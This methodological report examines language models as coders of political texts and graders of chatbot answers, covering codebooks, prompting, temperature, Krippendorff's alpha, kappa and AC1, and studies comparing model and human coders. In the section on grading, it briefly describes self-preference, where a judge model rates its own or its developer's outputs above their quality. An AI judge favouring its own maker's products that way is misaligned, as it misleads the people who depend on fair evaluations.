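# How reliable are language model judges as coders of sensitive political content?

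## What coding political content means, and how a language model does it

Content analysis is a research method for turning texts into data. Researchers define categories in writing, and readers called coders assign each newspaper article, speech or social media post to one of them. Political scientists use the number of texts in each category to find out, for example, how often candidates attack their opponents, or whether supporters of one party write about immigrants differently from supporters of another.

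Software has helped with this work for decades, mostly through word lists and statistical classifiers. Researchers checked its output against human labels and blamed any disagreement on the software, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recount in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have called that practice into question because a researcher can give a model the same written instructions as a human coder. Researchers now use these models to code political texts, and developers use them to grade the political answers of other models. In this report, a "judge" is a language model that does either job.

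### Units, codebooks and independent coders

A content analysis starts by dividing the material into units. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) lists programmes, scenes, articles, stories and single words as possible units. The choice of unit affects the result, because one hostile sentence can determine the label of a short post but have no effect on the label of an hour-long speech.

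The researcher then writes a codebook with a definition of each category, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples. Its main purpose is to narrow a concept. People mean many things by "dehumanisation", so the researcher has to pick one meaning and hold every coder to it. In *Intercoder Agreement with Atlas.ti*, a guide to the coding software, Krippendorff wants the researcher to write the instructions without reference to the particular texts that coders will receive. If a coder invents a new category, it counts only as a suggestion for the next version of the codebook.

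Several coders then apply the codebook without consulting one another. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give the example of five people who rated 40 newspaper articles about an election challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). One person's ratings might reflect only that person's quirks, but if five people working alone from the same instructions give the same ratings, the ratings more probably reflect something in the articles. Agreement between independent coders is called reproducibility. Stability is a weaker property, meaning that the same coder gives the same labels when coding the same texts again. Researchers report both as agreement figures, usually corrected for chance matches. According to Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, these figures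 test the coding protocol more than the people who applied it.

Labels are valid if they capture the concept they are supposed to measure, and agreement between coders does not guarantee this. A rule such as "code yes if the post contains the word *border*" would produce near-perfect agreement but be a very poor measure of dehumanisation. Lombard and colleagues describe a distinction between manifest content, which is on the surface of a text, and latent content, which a coder has to interpret. Most of the political categories that people argue about involve latent content.

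### One post, two readings

In a constructed example, a coder must decide, yes or no, whether this social media post dehumanises immigrants: "They are pouring over the border again and nobody stops them."

There is a good case for coding the post as a dehumanising metaphor. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, studied such metaphors in 400,000 American tweets about immigration, and "pouring" is the first example word listed for their water category. They told coders to attend to the author's language and disregard their stance. On their account, water metaphors present the country as a container and immigrants as a force pressing on it, and the post does this whatever its author intended.

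There is also a good case for answering no. People say that crowds "pour" out of football stadiums without causing offence. Mendelsohn and Budak found the water metaphor in tweets that welcome immigrants, including one about a "wave" of newcomers who had enriched the country, and they regard such language as largely conventional. The narrower definition that Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) use in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* would exclude the post. They count a comparison of people to animals or objects only if it comes with an intent to cause harm, and the post complains at least as much about the authorities who stop nobody. They also gave their coders a "Not Sure" option for missing context, and this post lacks a lot of context. It never identifies "they", and its author may be quoting a politician to mock him. Engelmann and colleagues did not count retellings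 of someone else's dehumanising remark.

Nakamura and colleagues, following Krippendorff, argue that readers bring meaning to a text, so two careful coders can read the same passage differently without either making a mistake. A tighter codebook can prevent some of these disagreements, but probably not all.

Mendelsohn and Budak recruited 617 people online and collected about eight yes-or-no judgments per tweet. Agreement among these people was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers who had pilot-tested the codebook. Mendelsohn and Budak used the share of people who answered yes as the reference label, the label against which they compared the models. Other projects use adjudication, which resolves conflicting labels into a single final one. Either way, the reference label depends on people's decisions and can be wrong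 or open to dispute.

### From post to label

When a model does the coding, the codebook becomes part of a prompt, the text the model receives as input. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends putting the task and the rules in a "system prompt", which stays the same throughout, and the text to be coded in a "user prompt", which changes each time. The template of Nakamura and colleagues has seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, the category definition, the classification rules, the exact wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

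The model then predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fang and colleagues present this as a much enlarged version of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that token *i* comes next, and *s*ᵢ is that token's score. The model turns the whole prompt into a long list of numbers. To score a token, it multiplies each number by a weight it has learned for that token and adds up the results. The formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose that, for the border post, the score of "yes" exceeds the score of "no" by 0.5 and all other tokens have negligible probability. Then "yes" gets a probability of about 62 percent and "no" about 38 percent.

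The label a researcher sees depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At temperature 0 the model returns the most probable token, so it labels the post "yes" nearly every time. At temperature 1 it would label the post "yes" in roughly 62 runs out of 100. A researcher who keeps only the label from a temperature-0 run can't tell how close the call was. Using the model's probabilities preserves more of this information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares taking the judge's most probable rating with averaging all ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge puts 50 percent on a score of 3, 40 percent on 4 and 10 percent on 2, the first method gives 3 and the second gives 3.3.

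Researchers often also prompt the model to give a reason for its label. Fang and colleagues show how to force the output into a fixed format, with a field for an allowed score and an optional field for the reasoning. The reason helps a researcher spot a rule that the model misread. But the model generates the reason through the same prediction process as the label, so the reason is not independent evidence that the label is right.

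The output can also be a score instead of a yes or a no. Mendelsohn and Budak had the models list each metaphorical expression with its matching concept, then divided the number of expressions by the natural logarithm of the tweet's length plus one. The border post would get a word-level score of 1/ln(12), or about 0.40, if a model picked out "pouring" as a water metaphor. Mendelsohn and Budak added to this score a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembled stock sentences such as "They pour in."

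### What the researcher decides

Researchers make many of the choices that define a model coder. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) treats a model coder as the combination of a model version, a prompt and a set of sampling settings, so changing any of the three produces a different coder. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may alter the models they host without notice, so the coder can change without the researcher's knowledge.

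The effect of a prompt's wording depends on the model. Mendelsohn and Budak tried a short prompt and a longer one that explained each concept. They scored the results by the probability that a model ranks a metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The longer prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 0.64 to 0.70, but it lowered the score of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, from 0.66 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. The order of a codebook's entries can also matter. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) reversed the order in a political event-coding task, and 21.2 percent of the labels changed.

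The choice of scale also affects the coding. A yes-or-no question forces the border post to one side, while a five-point scale leaves room for "somewhat" but requires the codebook to define the difference between a 2 and a 3. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) examines rating on a scale, with a model placing sentences from British party manifestos between left and right. Adding definitions to the prompt reduced the model's typical error against expert ratings of social policy sentences from 0.99 points to 0.88, but the effect varied from sentence to sentence.

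Finally, the researcher decides how many times to run the model. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, had two models classify German news texts as political or non-political three times. GPT-4o gave the same label in all three runs for 98 percent of the texts, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so for 99 percent. That stability is high, but this was the easiest of the study's three tasks. Consistent labels can also still be wrong, because a coder who misunderstands the task in the same way each time will repeat the same mistakes.

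### Coding people's texts and grading models' answers

Language model judges code texts written by people, such as the border post, and grade answers written by models. In the second job, a user might ask a chatbot whether it is dehumanising to say that migrants are "pouring" over a border, and a judge would then score the chatbot's reply for political slant. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used model graders to evaluate their chatbots for political bias.

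Grading with a language model judge works in much the same way as coding. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes grading as *R* = *J*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ), where a judge *J* takes one or more candidate answers *C* and returns a result *R*, which may be a score for each answer, a ranking, or a selection of the best. Formats vary widely. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the judge to reason first and then give a score from 1 to 10, while the one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks for only a number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Both prompts cover general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Anyone who wants to grade political slant has to define it first, and so needs a codebook.

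The important difference is who wrote the text. In the grading job, models write the candidate answers, and one of those models may be the judge itself or a related model from the same developer. This can lead to self-preference, where a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Coding human texts does not raise that problem. The tweets that Mendelsohn and Budak used date from 2018 and 2019, before any of the models they tested existed. Newer collections of posts may well contain some machine-written text as contamination, whereas all the answers in the grading job are machine-written.

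Errors also have different consequences. Miscoding posts distorts a claim about people, such as how often one party's supporters dehumanise immigrants, while misgrading answers distorts a comparison between products, and the judge may favour its own maker's products.

### Why political content is hard on a coder

Readers can often guess a writer's politics from word choice alone, such as "illegals" or "undocumented", two of the search words in the tweets Mendelsohn and Budak collected. Replacing "they" in the border post with either word would not change the verb, so under a codebook that covers only the water metaphor, the label should not change either. A coder who changes it has reacted to the writer's presumed politics.

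Coders have political views of their own. Of the 617 people who labelled those tweets, 327 described themselves as liberal and 98 as conservative. Each tweet's reference label was the share of people who answered yes, so a different mix of recruits might have produced different labels.

Disagreement is also common over borderline cases. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares how people and models labelled German TikTok comments on immigration for hostility to immigrants. Their labels differed on comments aimed at Muslims as a religious group, such as a call for a "Muslim-free" country or place, and matched more often when a comment also used explicit immigration vocabulary. Coding such comments requires a political judgement about whether hostility to Muslims in Germany counts as hostility to immigrants.

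Many of the categories that matter most are rare. Engelmann and colleagues selected 918 passages using keywords likely to find dehumanising language, yet their two coders agreed on only 55 positive cases. If those were the only true cases, a coder who always answered "no" would be right on 94 percent of the passages but miss every case of dehumanising language. Mistakes on the few positives can also do harm. A platform may take down a post because of the label, or researchers may wrongly accuse a party's voters in a published study.

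### One coder for everything

Projects with human coders usually divide the texts among several people. A project that relies on a single language model judge gives every text to the same coder, so errors affect the totals differently.

Suppose a collection contains 600 posts as ambiguous as the one about the border, and a careful review would label half of them yes. A team of people who in effect guess on these posts, some leaning toward yes and others toward no, will get about 300 wrong. Their count of yeses will still be close to the correct 300, because the false yeses and false noes offset each other. A model that answers yes to all 600 is equally accurate, but all 300 of its errors are false yeses, so its count is twice what it should be. Averaging over repeated runs of the model does not help, because it removes random variation but not the lean toward yes.

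Such a lean can also create or exaggerate a difference between groups. Mendelsohn and Budak found that conservative authors used all seven types of metaphor more than liberals did, with the largest gaps for war and water. A judge that too often labels water words as dehumanising would therefore produce more false positives for conservatives and widen the gap. Haman warns about errors like these, which correlate with what the researcher wants to study. A lean can also be non-partisan. Puschmann and Meyer cite work on posts about the war in Ukraine in which models chose "neutral" more often than human coders did.

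Human coders can also share biases. Their errors cancel only to the extent that their leanings differ, and three graduate students from one university may share quite a few. But when members of a team disagree, the researcher can see it. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models code the same texts and found that the models disagreed far more often on texts that also divided people, so disagreement between models is a useful warning that a text is ambiguous. Repeated runs of one model can give a similar warning, though how useful it is varies. If the researcher runs one model once, the border post is recorded as a "yes", and unless the probabilities are kept, the data file does not distinguish it from a post that every reader would call dehumanising.

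## Agreement, reliability and correction for chance

Content analysts test a coding by having some of the texts coded a second time and reporting how well the two sets of labels match. The meaning of that figure depends on who did the second coding and how many matches would be expected by chance. Both points matter when the coder is a language model, because running a model again is much cheaper than having a person read the texts.

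### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability by the errors that a test of each can detect. A test of stability detects only a single coder's lapses and changes of mind. A test of reproducibility also detects differences in how coders read the texts or the instructions. A test of accuracy compares the labels with a trusted standard and can detect even a bias that all the coders share.

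Accuracy would be the best evidence, but Krippendorff notes that trusted standards for measuring it are rare. A researcher who had the correct label for every post would not need to code them. Researchers who report a judge's "accuracy" have often compared its labels with those of a few people. Unless they have separate evidence that those people's labels are right, they have measured reproducibility, with people as one coder and the model as the other.

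### Running one model twice

Running a model again with the same prompt and settings tests only its stability, and the result depends heavily on temperature. If the model assigns "yes" a 62 percent probability for the border post, as assumed earlier, two runs will almost always match at temperature 0 but only about 53 percent of the time at temperature 1 (0.62² + 0.38²). That underlying probability is the same at both settings, and neither match rate shows whether a different coder would call the post dehumanising.

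Lacy and colleagues made a similar point in 2015 about older coding programs, such as those that count words from a list. A computer repeats its instructions perfectly, including any typing mistakes people made.

Rewording the prompt is a harder test than rerunning it, because some labels may depend on the phrasing. Under Haman's definition, a model with a new prompt even counts as a new coder. But reproducibility in Krippendorff's sense requires different coders to follow identical instructions, whereas rewording changes the instructions and keeps the same model.

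### Two models as two coders

A researcher can also give the same codebook to a second model. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, to code 5,504 Reddit posts about AI companions. Fabes chose different developers to make it less likely that all three models would misread the instructions in the same way. Each model received the same prompt, had no access to the others' labels, and kept no memory of earlier posts.

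That procedure satisfies the simplest condition of independence, that coders don't confer. Krippendorff's conditions are stricter, and he warns that agreement will be deceptively high if the researcher recruits coders who know each other well, or trains them thoroughly without documenting the training. Two models trained on similar data look a lot like coders who trained together for a long time without any record of it.

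Human coders need a shared language and much shared general knowledge to apply a codebook at all. This shared background becomes a problem when it supplies an answer that the codebook does not. Suppose the codebook counts a metaphor as dehumanising only if the author intends harm, and two models both label every water metaphor "yes" because they associate such language with hostility. They will agree perfectly, and no agreement statistic can distinguish this from agreement that comes from the codebook. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about any coders who share a limitation in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data*.

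Models from different developers do disagree. Fabes's three models all agreed on only about 60 percent of posts when deciding whether a post was about the user's own relationship with a bot. Such disagreement is informative, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person, because two models probably have more in common.

### Three formulas

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two coders give the same label:

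$$A_o = \frac{\text{texts with matching labels}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of texts. Percent agreement is flawed because coders can match without reading anything. Two people who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question will agree about half the time, and coders who answer at random but both favour one answer will agree more often. Lombard and colleagues give an example in which two coders each say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and agree on 82. Two coders who said "yes" at random 90 percent of the time would also be expected to agree on 82.

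Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts this expected agreement and rescales the result so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

The term *p*₁c is the share of texts that the first coder puts in category *c*, and *p*₂c is the second coder's share. Multiplying them gives the probability that both coders would choose *c* if their choices were unrelated.

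Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. For two coders who label every text with unordered ("nominal") categories, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = 1 - A_o, \qquad D_e = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The labels from both coders go into one pool of *n* = 2*N* labels, of which *n*c are in category *c*. The expected disagreement *D*e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. Alpha also has versions for ordered scales, for any number of coders, and for data with missing labels.

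Kappa and alpha are usually close, but they differ when one coder leans toward one answer. Suppose a person and a judge code 100 posts. Both say "yes" to 30, both say "no" to 30, and they disagree about 40. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, kappa and alpha are both 0.20. If the judge says "yes" to all 40 and the person says "no", alpha is still 0.20 but kappa rises to 0.31. Kappa rises because it estimates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of "yes" answers, and that estimate falls when the two rates move apart. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, since systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliability. Alpha is therefore the safer choice for testing a judge that may lean, but it doesn't reveal the lean either, so the researcher also has to count how many disagreements go each way.

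### The rare-category problem

Two coders who agree on 90 of 100 posts can have very different values of alpha, depending on how often they use the category. The table compares a category that both coders rarely use with one that they apply to half the posts.

| | Rare category | Balanced categories |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 2 | 45 |
| Both coders say no | 88 | 45 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 5 | 5 |
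| Only the second coder says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 |

In the rare-category example, the pool of 200 labels contains 14 yeses and 186 noes, so

$$D_e = 1 - \frac{14 \times 13 + 186 \times 185}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.131, \qquad \alpha \approx 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.131} \approx 0.24$$

With balanced categories, the pool contains 100 of each label, *D*e is about 0.503, and alpha is about 0.80. The observed disagreement is 0.10 in both cases. Alpha differs because the disagreement expected by chance is small when nearly every label is "no".

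The low figure reflects real disagreement about which posts belong in the category. In the rare-category example, each coder flags seven posts, but they agree on only two. A researcher who wanted to quote dehumanising posts, or count them by party, would have a list that mostly changes when the coder changes.

Three members of Nakamura's team coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. On average, they agreed 90 percent of the time about whether a text raised commercial issues, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.37. They agreed slightly less often about fiscal policy, at 88 percent, yet alpha was 0.73. Commercial issues were one of four categories in which fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive.

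They also warn that changing one label can shift alpha substantially in a sample of 100 texts with few positives. If both coders in the rare-category example had said "yes" to one of the ten disputed posts, alpha would have risen from 0.24 to 0.35. With balanced categories, the same change would have raised it only from 0.80 to 0.82.

Researchers sometimes blame low kappas on rare categories too readily. Fabes attributes his modest kappas, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.60, to one category dominating. But on whether a post concerned the user's own relationship, the final labels split 55 to 45, and kappa was still only 0.49. Pairs of models agreed on about 73 percent of posts on average, which is not very high for a yes-or-no question.

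### Do kappa and alpha treat rare categories unfairly?

According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints about kappa and alpha have multiplied since 2013. Critics find the coefficients unfair because they can change with how common a category is, even when the coders' skill stays the same. For example, two coders might each catch 90 percent of the dehumanising posts and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, with independent errors. Their alpha would be about 0.72 if half the posts were dehumanising, but about 0.41 if only 5 percent were.

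The statistician Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, defend it and set out the reasoning for two coders and two categories:

$$A_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{1/4}$$

π is the average share of posts that the coders label "yes", and the one-half is the probability that two coders who are both guessing will match. The fraction estimates how often a coder guesses, on the assumption that harder tasks produce more varied labels, so it is largest when labels split evenly. AC1 is about 0.89 in the rare-category example and 0.80 in the balanced one, whereas alpha is far lower in the rare-category example than in the balanced one.

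Feng and Zhao's main argument is that coders should guess more on hard tasks, so an estimate of chance agreement ought to rise with difficulty. They cite an experiment and a simulation in which alpha's estimate fell as tasks got harder. They conclude that alpha's correction mostly measures how lopsided the labels are.

Lacy and colleagues summarise Krippendorff's answers to his critics. He accepts that chance-corrected coefficients can be more sensitive to rare cases than to frequent ones. He suggests that a variable that hardly varies may not be very important, or that the test sample may contain too few examples of the rare category, in which case the researcher should deliberately sample more. Lacy and colleagues reply that rarity is sometimes the finding, as with the near-absence of older people and minorities from film and television. Feng and Zhao add that the problem persists in samples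 that meet Krippendorff's own criterion for adequate information. Sampling more positives also changes the quantity that alpha describes, so alpha for the two coders in the calculation above could rise from 0.41 towards 0.72 even if their coding did not improve.

Much of the dispute is about what "reliability" means. Feng and Zhao use it to mean the coders' ability to give consistent results, while Krippendorff uses it to mean whether a researcher can rely on the data. By Feng and Zhao's standard, it is odd for equally skilled coders to get different scores. But a coder who correctly flags 90% of dehumanising posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce much less trustworthy labels when the category is rare. If 50 posts in 1,000 are dehumanising, the coder will correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of the flags will be wrong. If 500 are dehumanising,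 the coder will correctly flag about 450 and wrongly flag about 25. Krippendorff's sense of the word therefore seems more useful for research that counts or compares those labels.

AC1 also has a weakness in that it can be high for a judge that gives every post the same answer. Suppose a person flags seven of 100 posts and a judge answers "no" to all of them. They agree on 93 percent of posts. Kappa is 0 and alpha is −0.03, which is right for a judge that has not distinguished between the posts, but AC1 is 0.92. Lacy and colleagues recommend reporting AC1 in place of alpha when agreement is high and alpha is low, but this judge would pass under their advice. Reporting both AC1 and alpha, with the full table of counts, is safer.

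### Where the thresholds come from

The usual standards come from Krippendorff's textbook. According to Lacy and colleagues, he advises relying on variables with an alpha above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes the 2004 edition, where he calls 0.80 "customary" and 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit". Neuendorf's *The Content Analysis Guidebook* (2002) reviewed several methodologists' rules of thumb. Lombard and colleagues quote her summary that 0.90 would be acceptable to everyone and 0.80 in most situations, but that there is great disagreement about values below 0.80.

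These figures are conventions. Lacy and colleagues write that the question of an acceptable minimum "has no definitive answer" and call for research on how reliability levels relate to valid conclusions. Krippendorff himself called 0.80 "a pretty low standard" compared with those in engineering and medicine. Lombard and colleagues surveyed 200 content analyses from the 1990s and found that, among those that stated a minimum, the average was 0.75. For their own survey they accepted a variable if alpha reached 0.70 or, failing that, if percent agreement reached 90 percent, a rule the rare-category example would have passed despite its alpha of 0.24.

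The same threshold also allows very different amounts of disagreement. An alpha of 0.80 means that coders disagree one-fifth as often as chance would predict. That allows ten disputed posts among 100 with balanced categories, but fewer than three in the rare-category example.

Hayes and Krippendorff's example of 40 newspaper articles shows two further reasons for caution. Alpha for the five people's ratings was 0.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a probability of about 95 percent that the true value was below 0.80, and about 1 percent that it was below 0.70. The 0.76 also depended on treating the ratings as an ordered scale, where confusing a 2 with a 3 is a smaller disagreement than confusing a 0 with a 3. When they treated the four ratings as unordered categories, alpha dropped to 0.48.

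Some researchers question whether agreement should be a precondition. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that a text can be ambiguous enough for coders to disagree validly. Even on their view, a researcher needs to know how much the coders disagree.

### Training, sampling and reporting

Alpha also depends on how the researcher prepares the coders. Lombard and colleagues recommend informal checks during training, then a pilot test on about 30 texts and a formal test during the main coding. Lacy and colleagues say coders should practise on texts from outside the study. But training can inflate agreement if coders settle on shared rules that aren't in the codebook. For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues did not train their coders, and they say their figures probably understate the agreement a trained team would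 reach.

For a model, the closest equivalent to training is revising the prompt on pilot texts. The researcher should keep those texts out of the reliability test, or the result will partly reflect how well the prompt was fitted to them. One advantage of using a model is that the prompt records everything the researcher tells it, whereas Lacy and colleagues observe that human coders receive much of their training orally, often without a record.

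Hayes and Krippendorff want the test texts to be a random sample of the material under study. A researcher who picks clear examples will get a high alpha that does not carry over to the rest. Lombard and colleagues suggest a sample of at least 50 texts or 10 percent of the collection, and rarely more than 300. That can be far too few for a rare category. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* offers the rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough to yield at least five chance agreements on each category. If two coders each say "yes" to 7 percent of posts, they will both say "yes" by chance to about 0.5 percent (0.07²), so five chance agreements require roughly 1,000 posts. An extra sample rich in likely positives can help the researcher revise the codebook, but its alpha should be reported separately.

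Each variable needs its own reliability figure. Suppose a judge reaches an alpha of 0.95 for whether a post is about immigration, 0.90 for whether it names a politician, and 0.55 for whether it dehumanises anyone. The average is 0.80, which meets the standard for firm conclusions, but dehumanisation, the variable the study is about, falls below even the standard for tentative conclusions. In Lombard and colleagues' survey, 59 percent of the articles that reported reliability gave no figures for individual variables.

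### Why correlation is not agreement

Researchers often compare a judge's scores with human scores using correlation, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose a person rates the hostility of three posts as 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and a harsher judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two never give the same post the same rating.

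For numerical scales, alpha weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Here the judge's rating is always two points higher than the person's, so the average squared difference is 4. The average squared difference between two ratings drawn at random from the pool of six is also 4, so alpha is 0. If the researcher counts every post rated 3 or above as hostile, the person's ratings give one hostile post and the judge's give three.

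Lombard and colleagues advise against using Pearson's correlation or Cronbach's alpha to measure agreement between coders. Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, measures whether coders' scores are consistent with one another. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that it is insensitive to how far the coders agree. A correlation is still useful to a researcher who only wants to rank posts from least to most hostile, because adding two points to every rating doesn't change the order. But a correlation is not enough for counting hostile posts or deciding whether a chatbot's answer is too slanted to release.

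### What the standards ask of a single judge

Running a single judge many times provides no evidence that its coding is reproducible by others. Testing that requires other coders to label a random sample of the same texts using the same codebook, without seeing the judge's labels. Lacy and colleagues recommend at least two coders, preferably three, including someone who did not develop the codebook. A researcher who has revised a prompt until the judge's labels looked right is a poor choice as the only human coder, because the researcher and the judge may agree for reasons that are not in the codebook.

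Using two or more human coders also lets us compare the judge's agreement with people to the people's agreement with each other. An alpha of 0.55 between judge and people suggests a problem with the judge if the people reach 0.85 among themselves. If they also reach only 0.55, the codebook or the texts are the more likely cause. Krippendorff adds that coders should reflect the range of people who will have to understand the results, which is a good reason to recruit coders with different politics for a category such as dehumanisation.

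The same requirements apply when the judge grades chatbots' answers, except that the random sample consists of answers and the people who grade them should not know which chatbot wrote each one. For both tasks, the researcher should report alpha with its confidence interval for each variable, and the number of disagreements in each direction.

Hayes and Krippendorff also require coders of a kind "common enough to be found elsewhere", so that others can repeat the work. A hosted model fails this condition once its developer changes or withdraws it. Recording the exact version helps others interpret the results, but once the model is gone, they can repeat the coding only if the codebook is clear enough for a different coder to apply.

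## How often models agree with human coders on political text

Two large studies have compared language models with other coders on political science data, and their main results seem to conflict. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025), in *Data annotation with large language models*, found that models agreed poorly with the labels the original researchers had used. Both studies drew on 14 published papers and concern texts that people wrote, not chatbots' answers.

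### Thirteen models and three PhD students

Nakamura and colleagues selected thirteen papers published in leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. As a hard case, they added a fourteenth on UN speeches that treat climate change as a security threat, because models have probably seen little text about that concept in training. They chose one yes-or-no category from each paper, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random from the paper's collection. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, coded the texts alone, using the same codebooks as the models.

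The table shows how well the three people agreed.

| Category | Krippendorff's alpha | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85% |
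| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

The 13 models were released over two years, from Mistral 7B in May 2024 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On the top seven categories, the human coders' alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the bottom seven, the human coders' average was 0.28, and the same 12 models had average alphas with them of between 0.29 and 0.44.

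On the harder categories, these models agreed with the human coders slightly more than the coders agreed with one another. This is partly because Nakamura and colleagues grouped the tasks by the human coders' alpha, so any task on which the three happened to disagree unusually often went into the bottom group. A model can also exceed the human figure by being more consistent. Suppose each coder gives the label that most careful readers would choose 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two such coders will match on 68 percent of texts (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always gave that label would match each of them on 80 percent.

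### Where the disagreements fall

Nakamura and colleagues also asked whether models and people struggle with the same texts. They set one person's labels aside, checked whether the other two people agreed, and then compared each model's labels with the ones they had set aside. On the top seven categories, the models matched that person 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 percent when they didn't. On the bottom seven, the figures were 81 and 65 percent. This suggests that models and people struggle with some of the same texts, since errors unrelated to human disagreement would have been spread more evenly. Some drop is unavoidable, however, because a person's label is hard to predict on a text that has already split two others.

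Disagreement among the models followed the same pattern. Nakamura and colleagues measured it for each text as

$$2p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of the 13 models that say "yes". The measure is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when one dissents and 0.26 when two do. On the top seven categories it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that split them, and the bottom seven gave similar figures.

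An average disagreement of 0.250 is still only about what a split of eleven models against two would produce. Disagreement varied a lot around this average, but the figure implies that the models largely agreed with one another on many texts that divided the human coders. A researcher who looked only at the models' labels would think the correct label for some of those texts was settled.

Coders may disagree about a text because it has no single right answer under the codebook, or because the right answer requires knowledge that most coders lack. To find out which, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with relevant expertise, two for the speeches on climate security and three for a task about World Bank loan conditions. For each task, the experts coded the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another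 93 percent of the time on the first group and only 60 percent on the second. The test was small, but it suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Unclear rules probably contributed, since Nakamura and colleagues had reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles. When they rewrote one of the vaguest codebooks, the human coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

### A replication with lower agreement

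Yang and colleagues used 15 models to relabel the data from their 14 papers. When announcing the results that October, Yang (2025) called the models' reliability against the original labels "pretty low" and agreement among the models "only moderate". According to published reading notes on the paper, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between models and original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. The notes also report that replacing the original labels with a model's changed a study's conclusions 37 percent of the time.

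The two studies' results differ less than their reported ranges. Nakamura and colleagues' range of 0.47 to 0.64 covers only the categories on which people agreed best. Over all 14 categories, the 12 newer models must average between 0.38 and 0.54. If the range of 0.12 to 0.41 also describes averages over all 14 papers, the two sets of results are close, though a real difference remains.

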